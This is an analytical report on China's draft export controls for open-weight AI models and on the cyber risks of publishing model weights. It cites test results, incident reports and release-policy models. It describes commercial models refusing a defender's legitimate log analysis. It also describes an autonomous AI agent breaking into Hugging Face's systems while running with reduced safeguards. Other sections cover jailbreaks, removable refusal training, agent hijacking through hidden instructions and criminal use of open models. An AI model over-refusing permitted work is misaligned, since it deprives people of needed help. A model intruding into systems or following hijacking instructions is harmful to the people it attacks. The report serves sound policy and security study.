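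On the evening of 23 October, MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed its export registration with the commerce ministry. The notice covered models it had recently released and others it expected to release, so the ministry now learns of at least some open models before the public does. MiniMax's shares had closed up more than 16% that day, according to 人民财讯's *MiniMax：完成若干模型的开源及海外授权使用所需商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The notice came out after trading had ended, so investors were probably reacting to the previous night's post.

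### Which models the draft would restrict

A large model would be restricted if it meets any one of three tests. Kimi K3 meets at least two.

| Test | Threshold | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | At least 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Uncertain |
| Size | At least 2 trillion parameters | Met, with 2.8 trillion |
| Ranking | In the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export | Met at launch |

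*China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE, reports that independent evaluators ranked K3 third among all model families on several benchmarks combined.

The computation test is harder to meet than it looks for a model with a mixture-of-experts design. A common rule of thumb puts the number of training operations at

6 × (parameters used for each token) × (tokens in the training data).

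A model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token, as Kimi K2 does, would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations only after training on about 520 trillion tokens. Large models of 2025 were typically trained on about 15 to 40 trillion. K3 is bigger, and Moonshot may have trained it for much longer. Still, if the ministry counts all of a model's parameters, large Chinese models will probably exceed the size limit well before the computation limit. Alibaba's promised open release, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8, would also exceed the size limit.

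A developer could avoid the size test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, but a model of that size would still need a licence if it ranked in the top ten. The ranking restriction can be temporary, since a model ranked third drops out of the top ten once eight better ones appear. If that took four months, the developer could then export the model without a licence, as long as it was below the other two thresholds. A model of K3's size would remain restricted however outdated it became.

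The ministries would control some models regardless of size. They would ban the export of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and restrict those trained on "important data", the category below it. They would also ban the export of agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. They would restrict other agents that can break a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once and use at least 200 tools.

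The ministries would also ban exports of AI that writes and alters malicious code, and restrict exports of AI that helps find software flaws. In their published explanation, they don't say whether a general model with these skills would count. Moonshot removed some cybersecurity material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it began selling a week after the announcement. It may have done so because of the proposed controls, since officials had consulted leading companies before announcing them, but it could equally have been worried about misuse or American reactions.

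### Why using an API is not an export

The commerce ministry explained its reasoning in a question-and-answer page on 16 October. The main question for any way of offering a model abroad is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A Brazilian company that uses Kimi's API never receives the weights, and Moonshot can cut off its access. If Moonshot installs the model on that company's machines, it hands over the weights and loses that control.

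| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version running on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| The developer's own cloud abroad | Covered, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
| A foreign customer's servers | Covered, and normally needs a licence |
| New public release of the weights | Covered, with an automatic licence |
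| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The exemption for lightweight versions does not quite follow from this reasoning, because a phone that runs a model holds a copy of its weights. The ministry may consider models of that size harmless.

The API exemption protects Chinese developers' largest source of direct revenue. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says it could allow companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba to keep expanding abroad while Beijing gains more oversight of sensitive transfers. The exemption also makes closed models a little more attractive, since a developer can sell API access to a restricted model worldwide without telling the ministry but must register before publishing the weights.

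An API is a poor substitute for exporting weights if a developer is short of chips, as Moonshot was, or has customers who refuse to send data to China. Those customers want a copy of the weights on their own machines, the kind of export the ministries want to control. Developers could host a model on their own clouds abroad with an automatic licence, but they would first need to obtain the chips.

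A foreign laboratory with API access could also copy some of a restricted model's abilities through distillation, by training its own model on the outputs, as American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing to American models. The ministry doesn't mention this in its explanation. Such copying would matter more if Chinese models took the lead.

### What happens to a new open release

The ministries would not control technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The ministry treats the release itself as an export, and the word "already" means the exemption begins only once the weights are public. If publishing a model were enough to exempt it, no open release could ever break the rules.

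Under the final rules, a developer with a new restricted model would report the release, receive an automatic licence and publish. The ministry calls this 即报即出, roughly "report it and it can go". After that, Amazon could host the model and a university could adapt it without involving the ministry. K3 meets two of the tests for restriction, but its weights have been public since July, so the draft doesn't affect them. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, but the newer model was not exempt, because its own weights were not public when registration began.

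Officials' power under this rule depends on how automatic the licence is. The spokesperson said the licence would "basically" achieve immediate release, but did not say whether officials could refuse or delay one. To stop a particular release, officials could argue that the model belonged in a prohibited category, for example because of its training data, or they could telephone the company and ask it not to release the model. The spokesperson also said the ministries would keep adjusting the list, so they could later end automatic licences for the strongest models. The lawyers who spoke to Yuyuan Tantian were still waiting for clearer operating guidance.

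These powers work only before a release, because the ministry cannot recall published weights any more than another government can.

### Whether Beijing is ending free release at the frontier

Some evidence suggests that Beijing is preparing to stop giving away its best models. In July, officials considered keeping future models in China, and a few months later they proposed restrictions on models in the world's top ten. Chinese companies can freely export weaker models, so the restrictions would cover the ones most valuable to keep. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), by the columnist Catherine Thorbecke in The Straits Times, describes anxiety abroad that Beijing might cut off models that many start-ups and research institutions now depend on.

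Thorbecke thinks Beijing is making clear that it can stop the releases, though it is not doing so now. In July, before there was a draft, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China similarly expected Beijing to remain committed to open source while tightening its control. Her reasoning was that officials wanted competitive models but also worried about security and about keeping developers manageable.

Events since 16 October support Thorbecke. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within days. On 4 November, while the registration duty was in force, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which was still the best open-weight model available a month later. A government ending free release at the frontier would have stopped a model like this. Officials probably did not cause the twelve-day wait between Moonshot selling the model and publishing its weights, since Moonshot had waited eleven days with K3,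 before registration was required.

State media have also continued to promote openness. A Global Times commentary of 12 November says China has not responded to American chip controls by putting up barriers of its own. Yuyuan Tantian observed that the commerce ministry gave more detail about what it would not control than about what it would. Both publications have an interest in reassuring foreign customers, so their statements are weaker evidence than the releases.

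Webster points out that observers have expected Beijing to force Chinese AI companies to close their models since R1 came out in January 2025, yet the companies kept releasing open ones. Until October, though, officials had no formal procedure for stopping a release.

The draft shows what powers officials want more clearly than how they plan to use them. It would be useful both to a government that intends to close its best models next year and to one that hopes never to refuse a release. The few weeks of practice since October suggest that Beijing is keeping its open-weight strategy and adding a power to stop it. They give little indication of what officials would do with a Chinese model that was clearly the best in the world, or one that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

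### Was undercutting the leaders ever the main aim?

If Beijing did stop releases at the frontier, it would be hard to argue that its main aim had been to hurt American companies. As in the earlier example of program repair, an open-weight model threatens the leader's price for a hard task only when it is nearly as good as the leader's model. The ranking test would therefore restrict the releases that do most to limit what leaders can charge for hard tasks. A government that mainly wanted to undercut the leaders would hold back its weaker models before those.

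The Chinese government could still have valued undercutting American prices as a tactic for followers, to be dropped once Chinese companies had models they could charge for. But at the beginning of December, K3.1 Pro was still about three months behind the best closed models. Ending open releases then would ease the pressure on American prices before Chinese developers had taken the lead.

The draft rules let releases continue but give officials the power to stop them, which is consistent with several motives. Officials may want to weaken American companies, but they would make the same choice if they cared about prestige, demand for Chinese products or cheap software for Chinese factories. The ministry justified the controls by citing the risks of AI attacks on critical infrastructure and of technology spreading out of control. The draft suggests that officials want to be able to put those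 concerns ahead of whatever they gain from a release.

As one of its concessions, the commerce ministry promises extra help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, the Shanghai-based body that Xi Jinping promoted in his July speech. This is easier to explain as a bid for influence among those countries than as price competition. OpenAI and Anthropic earn much of their money in America and Europe, so a government trying to reduce their revenue would want Chinese models to be easiest to use there. The extra help can apply only to licences and installations for particular customers, because anyone in any country can download public weights.

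The new power could also make Chinese models less attractive abroad, even if officials never use it. Gradient Flow advises companies that depend on a Chinese open model to keep a backup supplier, since they can no longer assume each new version will arrive promptly with downloadable weights. A company that follows this advice can keep its current model if releases stop, but it can also switch more easily to an American one.

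It may be hard to tell when officials have used the power, because neither the ministry nor the developer would have much reason to explain why a model was withheld. If Alibaba never publishes the largest Qwen3.8, the ministry may have objected, or Alibaba may have decided, as it did with several earlier models, that it could earn more as the only seller.

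## Tests and incident reports: what becomes of safeguards once weights are public

After a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run it on machines the developer does not control, where most safeguards against misuse stop working. Government testers have measured how readily open-weight models help with cyberattacks and how good they are at them, but the evidence of actual harm is much less precise.

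### Controls that depend on the developer's servers

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests and also check each request as it arrives. Programs called classifiers block some requests and answers, while staff look for suspicious patterns across conversations and ban the accounts behind them. If someone finds a way around a filter, the developer can fix the filter for everyone at once. The developer can also give a new model to trusted users first, such as companies that maintain web browsers, and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

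| Control | Closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Applies to every user | Stays in the weights, but users can remove it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Cover all traffic | Work only on hosts that choose to run them |
| Monitoring | Covers all use | Each host sees its own customers, and nobody sees private use |
| Account bans | End access to the model | End access to one host |
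| Staged access | Trusted users go first | Ends on the day of publication |
| Repairs and withdrawal | Affect every user | Leave existing copies unchanged |
| Leaving material out of training | Limits what the model learns | Lasts until someone trains the model on that material |

People who use a published model through a host still face whatever controls that host applies. But 26 companies were selling Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash within three weeks of its release, so a customer banned by one could try another. Someone who runs the model privately faces no outside controls. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the loss of these controls as permanent.

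### How often open-weight models refuse

In September 2025 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, wording meant to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models in the comparison answered 8%. The American models CAISI evaluated included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, so the difference probably came more from how carefully developers trained their models to refuse than from whether they published the weights.

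CAISI's announcement quoted the commerce secretary praising American dominance in AI, and the agency had an interest in showing DeepSeek's weaknesses. Its later reports are more mixed. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Zhipu's model refused most of 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even with a jailbreak. But it didn't refuse any of the ten tasks in which an AI agent had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

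The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its biology tasks and none of its offensive cybersecurity tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Security professionals do the same offensive work to test their own systems, so a model that refused every such task would be useless to them. The developer of a closed model can check who is asking and what else they have asked for, but a downloaded model receives only the request.

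CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than American models did. The testers did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result measures how readily the model answers rather than how dangerous its answers are.

All of these tests used the models with their refusal training in place. Anyone running a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, so CAISI treats the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

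Some safety training should survive publication because users want to keep it. For example, a company whose AI agent reads its email has no reason to remove protection against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document for someone else's agent to carry out. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on American frontier models, but none of 31 publicly known attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2.

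### OpenAI's worst-case test

If users can remove refusals, a developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know what it can do without them. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity, then compared them with other open and closed models (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

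Even the altered gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but it did not advance the open frontier by much. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

This test is more demanding than counting refusals, but it has two weaknesses. First, although OpenAI has more expertise than most attackers, someone with more time or better methods might later get more out of the model. Second, comparing a new model with those already available can justify a long series of releases. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can say that its own changes little, even if the tenth is far more dangerous than the first.

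### How far behind on cyberattacks

AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that require an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier.

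AISI also used simulated networks in which an agent has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. One of them, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks and cannot tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of the long attack.

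Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent estimate, from 16 October 2026. It uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests on one scale. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that scale, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

| Tester and measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
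|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined cyber score | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI's unpublished tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so by its measure the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. Epoch AI's October figure suggests that followers are further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability, where Epoch AI found an average lag of four months. The October figure does not show that the gap widened again, because AISI and Epoch AI use different tests.

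A lag in months says little about how much better the leading model is. CAISI's scale treats models like students taking an exam with questions of varying difficulty. If θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty, the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>).

In its May 2026 evaluation, which covered cybersecurity, mathematics, science, reasoning and programming, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. Every 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of success by ten, so on a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier, but the model appeared to be about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report.

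The same scores can also hide differences between kinds of work. An independent evaluation that Lawfare quotes found Kimi K2.5 competitive on structured security tasks with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both released at most about two months earlier. Kimi K2.5 was not as good at discovering and exploiting new flaws.

### What Kimi K3 could do

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, just before Moonshot published its weights. They could run only a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software Chrome uses to run programs.

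K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The consultancy RANE had described GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding flaws, but it was weaker at exploiting them. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, the model scored 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview.

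K3 did better on the simulated network. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once:

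1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 0.65.

Real attackers would find this harder. The simulated network has no defenders, raises no alarms and was built with a route for the attacker to follow. The attacker also starts with access to the network. Ten noisy attempts on a bank would probably be noticed. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once someone directs it and gives it initial access.

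Irregular, a security company, ran K3 on its own servers and reached a compatible result in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack, adapting publicly known techniques as it went.

These comparisons also understate how useful an open-weight model can be to a criminal. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the filters around the American models to measure their full ability. Customers get those models with the filters on, so the most capable closed model may refuse work that K3 will do.

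On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Each would have required one click from the victim. Browser developers publish source code changes before every user has received the update, and a reader who understands a fix may be able to infer the flaw behind it. A skilled person could already write such attacks, but a cheap model can do it faster and for more programs, so developers have less time to deliver updates.

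### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

On 24 November 2026, three officials of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* describes attackers using agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let an AI model search for weaknesses and try to exploit them with little supervision. Security teams designed these frameworks to test their own organizations. The effects on victims ranged from interrupted services to compromised systems.

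*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the officials attributed the attacks' speed, persistence and low cost to these frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorized access to models that developers still host, including closed ones. The NCSC gave no figures for either open models or resellers, so its report does not show how many attacks used downloaded weights.

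Investigators can usually see what an attacker did to a network, but not which model the attacker used to choose the steps. An attacker can also switch between models, since a framework can work with several. Even a complete count would not show how many attacks open-weight models had caused, because without them some attackers would have bought access from a reseller or worked by hand. The frameworks were also improving at the same time. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC named six frameworks, with Artex the most prominent.

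The size of the increase is also uncertain. Three weeks earlier, at the launch of the NCSC's annual report, officials warned of a coming rise in incidents but said experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws AI was finding (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*). Both statements can be true if many attackers used AI for attacks they would have tried anyway, or if attacks grew more slowly than discoveries.

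There is better evidence that some criminals use Chinese open-weight models. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said in November that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly let AI agents make decisions. He said older models such as DeepSeek's worked well enough for many of these groups and had safeguards that were easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in. About 90 minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how a website handled its database. Johnson, who reported Loui's account, does not say which model the attacker used.

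The current capability lag does not protect the victims of attackers who are content with older models. If a government had stopped the release of K3 in July, that would not have affected criminals already using DeepSeek. The lag matters more for attacks that only the newest models can carry out, and the NCSC had seen few signs of those. It found no attackers exploiting new kinds of weakness, and said ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

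### Misuse of closed models, and the cost of chips

Keeping weights private does not stop misuse. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Together, the users had asked for help with every stage of an attack, from gathering information about a target to causing damage. The study included only banned accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail about what the users had done.

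Because its models are closed, Anthropic could study the accounts and ban them, but only after the misuse had begun, and it could not see how people used other models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. No developer has an equivalent list of people misusing downloaded weights. Published cases may therefore overstate closed models' share of the problem.

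Criminals can buy a model instead of preparing one themselves. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets sell custom models, AI hacking services, and models whose refusals have already been defeated. Some of these products may rely on closed models and some on open ones.

The cost of chips remains an obstacle to private use of the largest models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page on a Dell site lists a server built around Nvidia's B300, one of the most advanced AI chips. That is consistent with the Zhipu engineer's argument to Cheung and Wang that few people could run the largest models at a dangerous scale. An attacker can rent such a machine by the hour, though, as CAISI did when it ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers. Renting leaves a payment record, but the cloud company may not know what the model is doing.

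Buying tokens from a host is cheaper still, though it gives the host a chance to notice misuse. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but a criminal could buy more than 70 V4-Pro attempts for the price of one Opus attempt.

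The hardware obstacle also shrinks over time. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier AI within a year. The most capable open-weight models are large, but someone with an ordinary gaming computer may be able to run a model of similar ability a year later.

### What defenders gain

Open weights help defenders for some of the same reasons they help attackers. A power company can use a downloaded model to examine its software without sending the code to anyone else, and no developer's filter will block a legitimate test. AISI adds that some AI safety research, including part of its own, requires access to the weights.

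Moonshot makes a similar argument for K3.1 Pro, saying that open models help more organizations inspect their own software, including older systems that receive little attention. That could matter a great deal to a small hospital that cannot afford a security team. Moonshot has an obvious interest in the argument, and it does not say how many flaws defenders have found this way.

Plenty of evidence shows that AI in general helps defenders. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Volunteers and companies working on the core of the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Like the NCSC's figures on attacks, these figures do not separate open models from closed ones.

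After finding a flaw, defenders also have to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else, and install it on every affected machine. Johnson mentions outages in the United States that seem to have resulted partly from companies rushing to install so many fixes. A hospital may have to cancel operations if its AI agent crashes its systems, whereas an attacker loses little if an agent crashes a target. David Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He expected attacks to grow while automated defences caught up.

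Chismon's argument applies to closed models too. Open release adds to the imbalance if attackers would otherwise have had trouble getting access, and reduces it if defenders would have had that trouble. Large companies can usually buy access to a closed model, so the defenders who gain most from open weights are those with little money or with data they cannot share. These defenders may also be the slowest to install fixes.

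### Safeguards inside the model

A developer can try to make a model safer to publish by filtering dangerous material out of its training data. Filtering aims to keep the model from learning information that refusal training would teach it not to use.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text from which they had filtered material related to biological threats. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the dangerous knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training on relevant text. It took less than a tenth as much effort to defeat safeguards added after the main training.

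The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it along with a question, so an agent that can search the web or read scientific papers may recover much of what its developer left out. The filtered models were tiny compared with K3, and a larger model may be able to work out some of the missing facts from related science.

Filtering is probably harder in cybersecurity. Dangerous biology depends partly on specialized facts that a model doesn't need for writing letters or software. But the skills for exploiting a program overlap heavily with those for repairing one, and many customers pay to use models for programming.

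*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot filtered both the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises for K3.1 Pro, while trying to preserve general programming skill. The model still succeeded about four times out of five on the company's own test of exploiting flaws. Filtering the new material could not remove what the model had already learned as K3, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had filtered their data from the beginning.

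Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A follower can meet that standard without removing anything from its model, as long as a closed model is better at hacking. A stricter standard would compare the new model with those people can already download, although a series of small improvements could still pass.

AISI says that no current approach guarantees safety but that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk. A developer could filter the data, test a version without refusals, and let defenders use the model before releasing its weights. Moonshot already sells access to its models for 11 or 12 days before releasing the weights. Companies could use that time to look for flaws in their own software, though many organizations take much longer to install a fix.

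Each of these measures protects people only from the model it applies to. Anyone who finds K3.1 Pro too limited for an attack can still download the original K3, which Moonshot published three months before it announced the filtering.

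## Models of delay: what a follower's release does to a leader's restraint

A developer that withholds a dangerous model makes everyone else wait for one like it. Attackers may get theirs before defenders do, in which case withholding can do harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem mathematically.

### Who gets a substitute first

Commey imagines a laboratory that has already trained an AI model useful for both attack and defence, and asks which release policy would be best for society. Three groups might use the model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organized criminal group, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries. Opportunistic adversaries mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are scattered software maintainers and organizations, many with little money.

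If the laboratory restricts its model, sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ<sub>S</sub> per year and defenders at a rate λ<sub>D</sub>. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 and 0.70 give adversaries an average wait of 1.05 years and defenders 1.43 years. Every route to a substitute adds to the rate, so a follower that publishes similar weights shortens both waits.

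Releasing the model adds nothing for people who would have had a substitute anyway. If a group's access is worth *q*, the capability it can expect to gain from a release, *t* years later, is

*q* × e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>.

With *q* set to 1 for everyone, after one year release has added 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.50 for defenders, who would have waited longer without it. But opportunistic adversaries gain nearly the full 1, because they have hardly any other way to get such a model. Adversaries also gain more than defenders if defenders would get the model sooner without release. At rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, adversaries gain 0.82 and defenders gain 0.22.

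### Comparing four release policies

Commey scores each policy by its total effect on society:

*W* = ∫ e<sup>−ρ*t*</sup> (*b* − *H*) d*t* − *I*, summed over all future time.

Here *b* is the yearly benefit of access, including privacy, competition and local control. *H* is the yearly harm, part of which is opportunistic misuse. The rest rises at an increasing rate as sophisticated adversaries get further ahead of defenders. *I* is a one-time loss from irreversible actions, especially publishing the weights, and ρ discounts later years. Defenders become more effective as more of them take part, because extra maintainers cover programs that others would miss.

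| Policy | Score with Commey's starting values | Share of cases in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access through the developer | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Chosen defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The last column comes from 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Commey chose the input ranges rather than estimating them from data, so the percentages are not probabilities. Wider ranges raise the share for controlled access to 32.3%, and narrower ones lower it to 7.7%. The best head start for defenders, 1.72 years, is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so it is not a reliable estimate of how long a real one should be.

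Withholding helps most when opportunistic misuse would be severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes. Controlled access is the best policy in 38.2% of cases in the top quarter of the misuse range and 2.5% in the bottom quarter. Controlled access does worst when adversaries have other means of access that ordinary defenders lack. Removable safeguards are still worth having if they stop enough casual misuse to outweigh the legitimate work they obstruct.

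Commey gives a real example of restrictions hindering defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The company first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with commercial AI models, but they refused because the records contained real attack code. Hugging Face completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. The incident shows that filters can block a legitimate defender, but not how often this happens.

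Commey also considers a state adversary that already holds an adequate substitute. Restricting the laboratory's model then cannot take that capability away, and open release with safeguards is better if

extra benefits + harm prevented by defenders − extra misuse > ρ × extra one-time loss.

A follower's open release gives defenders and opportunistic attackers a substitute on the same day. Commey assumes that groups find substitutes independently, which rules out a single release that supplies both. After such a release, the leader's restriction matters only for whatever its model does better than the published one.

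### How much time the Mythos restriction bought

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous public model, had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software, and that an Anthropic researcher said Mythos could find tens of thousands and write working attacks for them.

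*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes Project Glasswing, a programme to fix software flaws before Mythos, or another model like it, became widely available. Its members, which included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 others, were to use the time to repair their own software. Anthropic provided $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to organizations that maintain open-source software.

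If open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by a constant six to seven months, an open-weight model should have matched Mythos in October or November 2026. The table shows the chance that a team of defenders finishes its repairs in time for different lags. A team that works at a rate of μ per year finishes within *t* years with probability 1 − e<sup>−μ*t*</sup>. On average, the fast team takes about five months, which is Commey's starting value for selected defenders, and the slow team takes two years.

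| Lag | Open-weight match expected | Fast team finishes in time | Slow team finishes in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | August 2026 | 57% | 15% |
| 6–7 months | October–November 2026 | 74% | 24% |
| 10 months | February 2027 | 88% | 34% |
| 13–14 months | May–June 2027 | 94% | 43% |

The longest lag accounts for Mythos being unusually advanced. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that it was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. If followers keep pace with the trend and don't respond to the jump, those seven months add to the usual lag.

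All these chances fall if an attacker steals the model or gets a substitute some other way before a follower publishes one. With Commey's rate for sophisticated adversaries, the fast team's 74% becomes 61%, and even an unlimited window would not raise it above 72%. Commey's rate includes some chance of a rival's release, so 61% is probably a little too low.

A browser maker can find a flaw, test a fix and send it to most users within weeks. A hospital with old equipment may have to wait for the supplier to write the fix, and then for a day when it can switch the machines off. Such an organization may do better to use six months to disconnect vulnerable machines from the internet and learn to install updates faster, which would also help against later models.

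Many defenders got no head start. The programmer antirez argues that open-source maintainers outside these programmes find fewer flaws than they otherwise could, while determined attackers can get access to frontier models or train open-weight ones for the purpose. Anthropic's donations addressed part of this problem, but a donation to a large foundation may never reach a volunteer who maintains one widely used program.

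Anthropic also controlled only its own model, and a restriction by one leader gains little time if another leader sells a similar model with weaker controls. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* names Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as two of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the institute had seen, both in April. Epoch AI cites sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos on a range of tests.

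### Whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos

Some researchers thought the gap was small from the start. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports two studies in which small open models reproduced most of Anthropic's published analyses of flaws. But explaining a flaw that has already been publicized is much easier than finding it in a large program and writing a working attack.

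In July, Kimi K3 was still well behind, scoring 32% on ExploitBench compared with 57% for Mythos Preview and an average of 76.2% for the top American models by then (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

The evidence since then is less direct. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier. That puts it level with the frontier of March or April, around when Mythos was announced, so the estimate is too coarse to show whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos. Moonshot used its own scale to test how well K3.1 Pro could exploit flaws, and the results are hard to compare with those from ExploitBench.

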